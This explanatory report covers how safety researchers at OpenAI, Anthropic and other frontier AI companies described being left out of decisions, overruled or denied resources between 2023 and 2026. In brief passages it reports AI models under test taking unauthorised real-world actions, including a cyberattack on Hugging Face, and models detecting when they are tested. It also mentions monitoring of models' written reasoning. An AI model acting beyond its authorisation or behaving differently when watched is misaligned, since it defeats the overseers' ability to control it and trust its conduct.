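# Safety researchers' accounts of being left out of decisions at frontier AI companies, 2023 to 2026

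## What safety teams do in AI companies and how they can be left out of decisions

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ safety staff to study, test for or reduce the harm these models might do. Between 2023 and 2026, a number of these employees said in public, under oath or anonymously to reporters that their employers had launched products, entered partnerships or allocated resources without consulting them, had consulted them too late, or had heard their advice and decided against it. People often conflate these complaints in public debate, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of what safety staff do and who makes the decisions.

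Much of safety teams' work is running evaluations, or structured tests, before a release to see whether a model can do something dangerous. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a set of tests on biological weapons that covers the process from the first idea, through acquiring and multiplying the agent, to releasing it. Other safety staff research control, which means keeping a model within human instructions and noticing when it strays. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced an expansion of one such method, monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Others advise on policy. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how to prepare for highly capable AI until the company disbanded it in late 2024.

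AI companies create and disband safety teams, and outsiders cannot always tell which ones exist. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Preparedness team for catastrophic risks, to work alongside its existing Safety Systems team. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

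Executives decide on launches, partnerships and budgets, and the largest questions go to the board. Safety staff can't decide on a launch themselves, but they have a role in the process, which many companies set out in a safety framework. These published rules state which risks the company tests for and who decides whether it may release a model. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists conditions for halting development and arrangements for oversight among their shared features.

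### One launch, step by step

The second version of OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025, is detailed enough to follow from start to finish. OpenAI was still using it to rate models in September 2026, when the company's *Path to Astra* put a model called Astra in the highest risk class for cybersecurity. A replacement for the framework was on the way by then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

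After OpenAI trains a model, it first determines whether the framework applies. The framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, AI agents that substantially advance the frontier (including some that only employees use), and significant changes in how an existing model reaches users. Unclear cases go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which makes the final decision on whether the framework applies.

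Staff then run automated evaluations and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in AI self-improvement, and it can ask for slower and deeper tests before deciding. A model is rated High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. A model is rated Critical if it could create a new kind of threat, and it then needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The procedure therefore excludes many risks that might worry a safety researcher, such as political persuasion, which OpenAI handles under other rules.

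For a model above a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on what could go wrong, what protections exist and how well they work. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections inadequate and recommend changes. Safety staff have the most influence at this stage, but they can only advise. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI says leadership can also decide without the SAG, which has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

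The power to veto a launch at OpenAI belongs to directors. The board can reverse a launch decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet Californian and European law, set a firmer rule in May 2026 that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds protections that reduce the risk. However, the document refers to the older framework for the details of who decides.

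A researcher who tests a model contributes to a report, which goes to a panel of leaders who advise an executive. This distance between the researcher and the decision matters for understanding former employees' accounts. After a disputed launch, a researcher may say that nobody asked for their opinion while the company says that it consulted its safety panel, and both statements may be true.

A public launch also comes rather late in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets different protections for research, deployment inside the company and deployment to customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. A safety employee who joins at the launch review may therefore arrive after the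 more important choice has been made.

Leadership can stop the process at any of these stages, and did so in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, eWeek reported. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause announcement is weak evidence of how much influence safety staff have, since management may have acted on their advice or before they gave any.

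### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the board shared with Microsoft

Anthropic bases its process on Risk Reports, which it publishes with redactions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which has been in force since July, provides for external review of these reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also covers a review before internal deployment. An April 2026 revision gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the ordinary shareholders that appoints directors. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. None of these powers allows the trust to stop a release.

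In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They could not tell from most of the frameworks who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a post resembling an executive risk officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something close to one. The other eight companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described no such post. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less in practice than it has written down. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since.

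OpenAI and its partner Microsoft shared a second panel, the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed some OpenAI models. In an account prepared for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the board's processes began in 2021, before any law required them. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its later deployment in products. Staff gave the board files on the risks they had found and how they had measured and addressed them, with results from adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluators. GPT-4 went through this review. Microsoft then separately checked each product built on a model. Its account of the board covers what triggers a review and what goes into one, but not what happens if the board objects or someone skips the review. That omission became important in the dispute over a test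 of GPT-4 in India.

### What staff may see and whom they may tell

OpenAI promises its employees a summary of test results and of the SAG's recommendation on request, with limits for highly sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework through the Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to investigate them. OpenAI (2026) published a revised version of the policy in January. It applies to interns and outside contractors as well as employees, and defines a safety concern as any good-faith concern that a model or product could pose a risk of harm, so a tester does not have to point to a broken rule.

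The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to a process for staff to anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible noncompliance. A newer policy, which Anthropic issued internally in February 2026 and published in March, expands the reporting channels, protects against retaliation and lets employees ask about a possible violation without filing a formal report.

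These rights are useful, but they let employees only ask and complain, not take part in the decision. OpenAI gives its summary on request, so it reaches only people who know there is something to ask about, and the framework sets no date before a launch by which they must have it. Rank also matters, since the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the SAG and several executives may propose changes to OpenAI's legal-compliance framework, but the people who work under them are not listed among those who may.

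### Four forms of exclusion

Exclusion, in the sense used from here on, means being left out of a decision in one of four ways. The examples are invented.

- Not told: the company decides, and safety staff find out afterwards or never. A researcher who tests models for hacking ability learns from a newspaper that a partner firm has been using one for a month.
- Told too late: staff hear of the decision beforehand, but with no time left to affect it. Testers receive the final version of a model on Friday for a launch that management has fixed for Monday.
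- Overruled: staff have the information and the time, give their advice, and management decides against it. A review panel recommends holding back a voice feature for six weeks, and the chief executive releases it on schedule.
- Denied resources: staff know the plans and nobody rejects their advice, but they lack the people, money or compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, needed to train and study models) to do their work. A team with an approved study waits four months for chips that go to a product instead.

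The best-known complaint about resources concerns the compute for OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people, and dissolved it in May 2024.

A company can overrule its safety staff and still follow its written procedure. OpenAI's leadership has openly reserved the right to accept risks that its panel would not. An overruled employee has a complaint about judgement, possibly a very good one, but the company did hear the advice. If nobody told the employee about the launch, the complaint is about the procedure itself, and the company may have broken its own rules if its framework covered that launch.

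The evidence for each kind of exclusion also differs. OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, so there should be a written record when the group is overruled. Failing to tell a team about a decision creates no record in itself, and the company can often respond that someone else on the team knew. Late involvement is easier to check because it depends on dates. Checking a claim about resources requires knowing what the company promised and what it delivered, and the amount delivered is usually confidential. A single episode can involve more than one of these problems. For example, testers who start late have weaker findings to offer, and weak findings are easy to overrule.

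Staff can also be left uninformed without anyone intending to exclude them. Need-to-know security rules limit information about a project to the people working on it. OpenAI's framework calls for restricting access to systems and data in this way, with stricter limits and sometimes extra approvals for its more dangerous models. Anthropic published similar plans in 2024, with several clearance levels and separate compartments for sensitive material such as training techniques. The plans were meant to limit the damage from an attack and the risk from insiders, a reasonable concern for a company whose main asset can be stored on a set of hard drives.

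As a side effect, a safety researcher outside the compartment may not know that a model exists, and so cannot request a summary of its tests. The restriction is likely to be tightest around the most capable models, which safety researchers would most want to see. Researchers can therefore be right that they were not told about a model, but this is little evidence of the company's motive. It would help to know whether the compartment included any safety staff, and whether product staff of similar rank had access when safety staff did not. Companies seldom publish this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they disclose roughly how many employees have access to models in internal use, at what level of seniority and under what restrictions.

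### How to weigh an account

The accounts of exclusion come from statements by people who resigned or lost their jobs, open letters, press reports based on unnamed sources, and court testimony and internal records released in lawsuits. Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, but they testify only about what lawyers choose to ask. Readers cannot check what anonymous sources say, though it may be far more detailed. Research on whistleblowers and departing employees in other fields gives some idea of how far to trust people in this position and who tends to keep quiet.

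Three questions apply to every account: how close the speaker was to the decision, whether independent evidence supports the claim, and how the company replied. A member of the review panel knows what the panel advised, while a colleague two teams away may be repeating hearsay. Two former colleagues who have compared notes amount to little more than one witness, and a dated memo is stronger evidence than either colleague's word. A denial of a specific fact, such as OpenAI's insistence that its Preparedness team still exists, gives outsiders something to check, but a statement that the company takes safety seriously doesn't address the employee's claim.

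## What researchers leaving OpenAI said

Most of the best-known complaints come from people who resigned from OpenAI and gave their reasons in a post, an interview or a newspaper essay. The departures drew wide attention from the spring of 2024, a few months after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Pressure from employees and investors brought him back after five days, as Nolan recounted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025). Many who left refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which OpenAI means autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. More often they had lost an argument about priorities or no longer trusted the people in charge, and few say that the company withheld information from them.

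### Leike's thread and the company's answer

Jan Leike joined OpenAI in 2021 and led its Superalignment team from the summer of 2023 with Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. Both resigned in the same week of May 2024. The day after his last day, Leike explained his resignation in a thread on X (CNN, 2024). He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point, and that in recent years the company had put "shiny products" ahead of its safety culture and procedures (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

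Leike also said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had sometimes struggled for compute, which made its research harder and harder to get done. He was well placed to know what his researchers asked for and what they received, but less well placed to know why the compute went elsewhere. He gave no figures, and "sometimes" suggests the shortage was intermittent. Even so, the denial of resources he alleged is the clearest claim of exclusion in any of the resignation statements.

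Much of Leike's thread is about what OpenAI ought to do. He wanted the company to put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects on society, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). He feared that OpenAI was not on course to get these things right. One could say he was overruled in a broad sense, because he had argued with the leadership for a long time without persuading it, but he named no launch that he had advised against.

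Others soon overstated Leike's complaint. In *OpenAI*, a round-up of the departures, the blogger thezvi wrote that Leike accused the company of dishonouring its public commitments on compute. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but a shortage of chips would not by itself show that the company had broken that promise. Neowin reported in *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* that both heads of the team, Leike and Sutskever, had left after complaining about safety. But Goldman and Kahn noted that Sutskever's farewell post expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial".

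Altman first replied to Leike in a short post, saying he was "super appreciative" of Leike's work and very sad to see him leave, and agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", according to the Milwaukee Independent. That Saturday, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer statement. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called early for international governance and helped pioneer the testing of models for catastrophic risks. They said its teams had done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely and had kept improving the model's behaviour using what they learned after release. They conceded that the future would be harder and that OpenAI might delay launches if it needed longer to reach its safety bar.

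Altman and Brockman did not mention compute, the subject of Leike's most specific claim, or the Superalignment team that OpenAI had just dissolved. Their silence is at best weak support for his claim, since companies often decline to discuss such things. Their statement is more useful as a description of the underlying disagreement. They believed that "empirical understanding" would show the way to AGI, and their main example was a model that OpenAI had released and then corrected. Leike wanted more of the work done in advance. Axios thought that the departures might reveal a larger divide inside the company but were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent" over its strategy of speed, though the dissent in fact continued.

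### Kokotajlo, Saunders and Krueger

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, resigned in April 2024, a month before Leike. Quartz quoted him as saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He also wrote that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders and their ability to handle AGI. He gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company openly. An employee with full access to every meeting could make the same judgement about how people will behave in future, so it is not by itself a complaint about being excluded.

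Kokotajlo went further that August in an interview for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). He said that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and only about 16 remained. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and described people "individually giving up". He said that the company was increasingly marginalising those who focused on AGI safety, and that its communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what researchers could publish, with a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of AGI. His remark about marginalisation came closest to alleging that researchers were excluded from decisions, but he gave no specific decision or date.

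Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone who had left and had no access to private discussions after the board crisis, in which three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats. It felt to him as though Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then. He also acknowledged that friends of his still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, and that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. His count of departures is better evidence than his explanation for them, because a governance researcher would know which colleagues had left but could only guess at many of their motives.

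An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson did not dispute the figures. Goldman also cites the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who considered the threat to humanity overhyped and thought AGI was decades away. Someone who shared that view in 2024 might have seen the shrinkage as a sensible move of staff to more immediate problems.

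William Saunders, another safety researcher, had left some months earlier. Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024) grouped his reasons with Kokotajlo's, but that is a reporter's paraphrase. In August he and Kokotajlo signed a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. OpenAI opposed the bill, and they wrote that its complaints "do not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition betrayed a plan from 2022, under which companies would evaluate long-term risks, make voluntary commitments and use the results as a template for legislation. The letter is an accusation about OpenAI's politics and contains little about who took part in the company's decisions. Saunders gave a fuller account in later testimony.

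Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, resigned on 14 May 2024 and announced it in a thread eight days later. She wrote that she had decided independently and had quit a few hours before hearing the news about Sutskever and Leike. Her account is therefore somewhat stronger corroboration than one from a colleague who resigned because they did, although people at the same company hear many of the same things. She said she shared their concerns and had others of her own. She wanted OpenAI to improve its decision-making, documentation and policy enforcement, the care it took in using its own technology, and its effects on inequality, rights and the environment.

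Of those who left that spring, Krueger came closest to criticising procedure. As a policy researcher, she was well placed to notice whether OpenAI followed its own policies. But her list of things to improve is hard to evaluate, because she may have seen a product skip a required review or may only have thought the record-keeping was poor. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

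### Brundage, Campbell and Adler

In October 2024 Miles Brundage published the longest and least angry of these statements, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He had spent more than six years at the company, where he had been head of policy research and had advised executives and the board as senior adviser for AGI readiness. He said he was leaving because he wanted time for other research, more freedom to publish and less bias, and because he had done much of what he had set out to do. By contrast, Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, treated the departure as raising serious questions about OpenAI's culture and direction.

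Brundage's account suggests that he had good access to decision-makers. He says he had already told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, but he does not say whether they acted on his advice.

In the same post, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world is not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He added that being unready now did not mean being off track to be ready in time, though he thought substantial gaps remained. He called recent appointments to the board a step in the right direction and recommended working at OpenAI to many, perhaps most, people. He had helped write several versions of the company's publishing policy and thought some limits on publishing were reasonable, but for him they had "become too much".

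OpenAI moved the economists on Brundage's AGI Readiness team to its new chief economist and spread the remaining members across other teams. This was one reason Rosie Campbell left. She had joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the service through which outside developers use OpenAI's models, and later worked closely with Brundage. She had also led the Policy Frontiers team, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. In a farewell message to colleagues in late 2024, which she then made public, she wrote that she could no longer see a place inside the company for her kind of work, which had included testing for dangerous capabilities and considering whether AI systems might be sentient.

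Campbell thanked OpenAI for supporting this research for as long as it did. Changes over the previous year had unsettled her, and she asked colleagues to consider that the current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. Like Leike's, her complaint was about being denied resources, but it was gentler and concerned roles and teams instead of chips. She later testified in court about her time at the company.

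Steven Adler left OpenAI in mid-November 2024 but announced it only in late January 2025, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* (2025). During his four years there, he had led safety research and programmes for product launches and for more speculative long-term systems. That work would have shown him closely how the company prepared a release, but he did not draw on it in his announcement. He wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him and that no lab knew how to align AI, or keep it working towards human goals. He blamed a race in which even a lab that wants to act responsibly must keep up with rivals that cut corners. His complaint was about the whole industry, and he did not say that anyone at OpenAI had ignored him.

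Adler made a more specific criticism in April 2025, when OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. He was happy overall to see an update, but he accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments by dropping a promise to test models after extra training on dangerous tasks. Anyone can check whether the promise was dropped by comparing the two versions.

### Hitzig and Robinson

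Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She had spent two years as a researcher guiding safety policy and helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In an essay for The New York Times, she wrote that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, marriages and religious beliefs thinking it had no ulterior agenda, and she worried that advertising built on this archive could manipulate them. She did not object to advertising in itself, since models are expensive to run.

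Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's stated principles. She doubted that later ones would, because the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then backed away from those promises. She proposed paying for free access with revenue from business customers, or giving control over the data to an independent body with binding powers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Her criticism is a forecast about incentives, and the reports of her essay do not suggest that OpenAI hid its advertising plans from her or refused to hear her advice.

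Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* noted that the company had already said it keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them user data. Altman defended the advertisements in the same period, but in response to a television commercial by Anthropic. He said that OpenAI would never run the intrusive kind shown there, and that advertising would bring AI to people who could not afford a subscription. None of this addresses Hitzig's point that OpenAI might change its rules later.

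David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches during his three and a half years at the company.

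Robinson explained his resignation in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, places the essay alongside a series of disclosures about OpenAI's agents acting without authorisation. Robinson did not think another rule would help and wanted AI labs to run like nuclear plants, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

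He criticized the method that Altman and Brockman had defended to Leike in 2024. He objected that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. This differs from a complaint about being told too late, though the two sound a little alike, because a safety team can know the launch date months ahead and still find it too early. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

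### Which forms of exclusion they alleged

| Speaker and date | Position at OpenAI | Main complaint | Form of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-head of the Superalignment team | Products came before safety, and the team sometimes lacked compute | Denied resources |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April to August 2024 | Governance researcher | Loss of trust in the leadership, marginalisation of AGI safety staff | Unclear, no decision named |
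| William Saunders, August 2024 | Safety researcher | OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in apparent bad faith | None |
| Gretchen Krueger, May 2024 | Policy researcher | Poor decision-making processes, documentation and policy enforcement | Unclear, no decision named |
| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | No lab is ready for AGI, and publishing limits had become too tight | None |
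| Rosie Campbell, late 2024 | Policy researcher | No place left inside the company for her work | Denied resources |
| Steven Adler, January 2025 | Safety lead | All the labs are in a dangerous race | None |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Researcher on safety policy and pricing | Advertising will tempt OpenAI to break its own rules | None |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | Head of transparency work on the safety team | A culture of rushed launches and learning by failure | None |

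Two of the nine complained of a lack of resources, and two more hinted that they had been excluded but didn't say from what. In the published accounts, nobody's resignation statement described a particular launch or partnership that they had learned of too late or not at all. The departures are therefore much better evidence that experienced people disagreed with how the company weighed safety against speed than that OpenAI hides its plans from safety staff.

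Kokotajlo and Brundage also complained about limits on publishing, and in December 2025 a departing researcher accused OpenAI of silencing work on AI's economic harms, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. This complaint differs from being left out of decisions, since a researcher who cannot publish a paper may still have a say in launches. But limits on publishing leave outsiders with less research to check departing researchers' accounts against.

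Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work and was not safety staff, resigned in 2026 because the company had announced an agreement with the Pentagon before defining guardrails for it, according to a summary on daily.dev. OpenAI defended the agreement as a responsible path for national security work, with red lines against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* reported that Kalinowski also expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team".

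In February 2026, KFGO reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotic material on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". It is unclear whether her opposition led to her dismissal.

### How much weight a resignation can bear

A signed statement is easier to trust than an anonymous quotation because readers know what the person's job was, former colleagues can contradict them in public, and a researcher caught inventing things would find it harder to get another job. That is good reason to believe Leike when he writes that his team ran short of compute, but less reason to accept Kokotajlo's view of what OpenAI will do when AGI arrives, because an honest and well-informed person can easily be wrong about that.

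The statements are also short, and the speakers chose what to include. Nobody cross-examined them, and Adler did not immediately answer when Fortune asked for more details. Confidentiality explains some of the vagueness. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees, whom the press identified as safety researchers, for mishandling sensitive information. Anyone still deciding how much detail to put in a farewell post would have noticed. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he argued that OpenAI had to explain what kind of information could justify parting with employees, iFeng (凤凰网) reported.

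Salib (2024), a law professor, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the departures were themselves evidence. For someone who fears advanced AI, he reasoned, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work, with the best models to study, plenty of money and a good position from which to raise the alarm. Such a person would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety. Salib considered whether the safety team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, but rejected this explanation because Leike and Sutskever could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

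Salib's answer to the charge of careerism is convincing, but his main argument depends on OpenAI having been hard to replace as a place to work, and it was not. By August 2024, Leike was working for Anthropic, and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had just joined him there, Fortune (2024) reported. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $1 billion by September, according to Fortune (2024). People with these options could have left because they thought they could do the work better elsewhere, even if they didn't believe that OpenAI had abandoned safety. Salib also counted Sutskever's exit as a warning sign, although Sutskever had publicly said that he was confident in the company.

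Readers should treat the accounts of researchers who moved to competitors with some caution, because an Anthropic employee benefits if customers and recruits come to think OpenAI is careless. But these researchers may well have already cared about safety and chosen the employer that seemed to share their view. Not everyone went to a rival. Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit, and Campbell intended to take a break before deciding what to do next.

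Former employees' financial interests also raise doubts about their accounts. After Robinson's essay, some online commenters demanded that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold, 凤凰网 reported. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) also raised the question of a "reliable narrator" in its headline. Disclosure would be useful, but it might not do much to support the cynics. A former employee who still owns OpenAI shares loses money if the criticism hurts the company, and one who has sold them can speak without that risk, whether or not the criticism is true.

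## What researchers leaving other AI companies said

The best-known resignation outside OpenAI is Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic in September 2026. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, few departing researchers had publicly criticised Anthropic before then, and most had criticised OpenAI.

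Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. He had done this research for three years, mostly at OpenAI, and was not safety staff. He objects that both companies are racing each other towards something dangerous, but he does not claim that anyone excluded him or his safety colleagues from a decision.

### Coxon's charges against the two companies

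Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, though some press reports gave the day as Monday. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced all seven of Coxon's posts. In the first, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can build better versions of itself. He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

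He then gave a different reason why each company keeps building it. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he said, people understand the stakes well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first despite the risk. If he is right, safety staff with more influence might improve matters at OpenAI by explaining the danger to their colleagues, but this would do little good at Anthropic, where people already accept the danger.

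Coxon did object to who was making the decision. He called entering the final stretch of the race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (a workplace chat service). If this is a complaint about exclusion, it is about excluding everyone outside the company, and giving a safety team a veto over every launch would not have satisfied him.

Coxon was optimistic about coordination. Over the summer, AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Coxon thought such warnings had made it more realistic for American companies to agree on a slower pace. Preventing a global race might take more, he wrote, perhaps a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. That is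 a little unfair given these proposals, though Coxon did leave open who would enforce them.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought Anthropic was sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped justify pushing ahead. He finally left because of the pressure to race and the growing difficulty of monitoring models that can detect when they are being tested.

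Coxon therefore bases his charge of irresponsibility on the decision to race at all, and he does not accuse Anthropic of skipping a test or ignoring a warning. His admission that he had seen no compromise on safety makes him more believable, because someone trying to do as much damage as possible would be unlikely to volunteer it. It also means he offers no evidence of a breach of procedure. Gizmodo noted that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

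He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, but *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a Daily Caller report that he joined only in July, and mentions critics who put his stay at six weeks. Even four months is not long to learn how a company makes decisions, and a newcomer to pretraining would probably have seen little of its launch reviews. His view of OpenAI draws on much longer experience.

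Coxon had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, so he probably did not arrive looking for faults. He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Researchers who criticised OpenAI and then joined a competitor stood to gain from being believed, but Coxon said he was leaving the industry. He still owns OpenAI equity, which might gain value if Anthropic suffered, but he attacked both companies in the same post, so it seems unlikely that he resigned to help OpenAI.

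Sceptics also pointed out that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. Paddo took this to be an ordinary press embargo, which seems right. The timing shows that Coxon planned the announcement, but he could still be telling the truth.

### The replies of Hubinger and Marks

Two people who lead safety work at Anthropic soon replied to Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

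Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. He called Coxon's thread "very worth reading" and wrote that more senior employees of AI developers are generally more worried. He said researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no method that robustly aligns them. He described the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", as making AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. He also wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down", and that he had signed the July 2026 letter in which employees across the industry asked for ways to do so.

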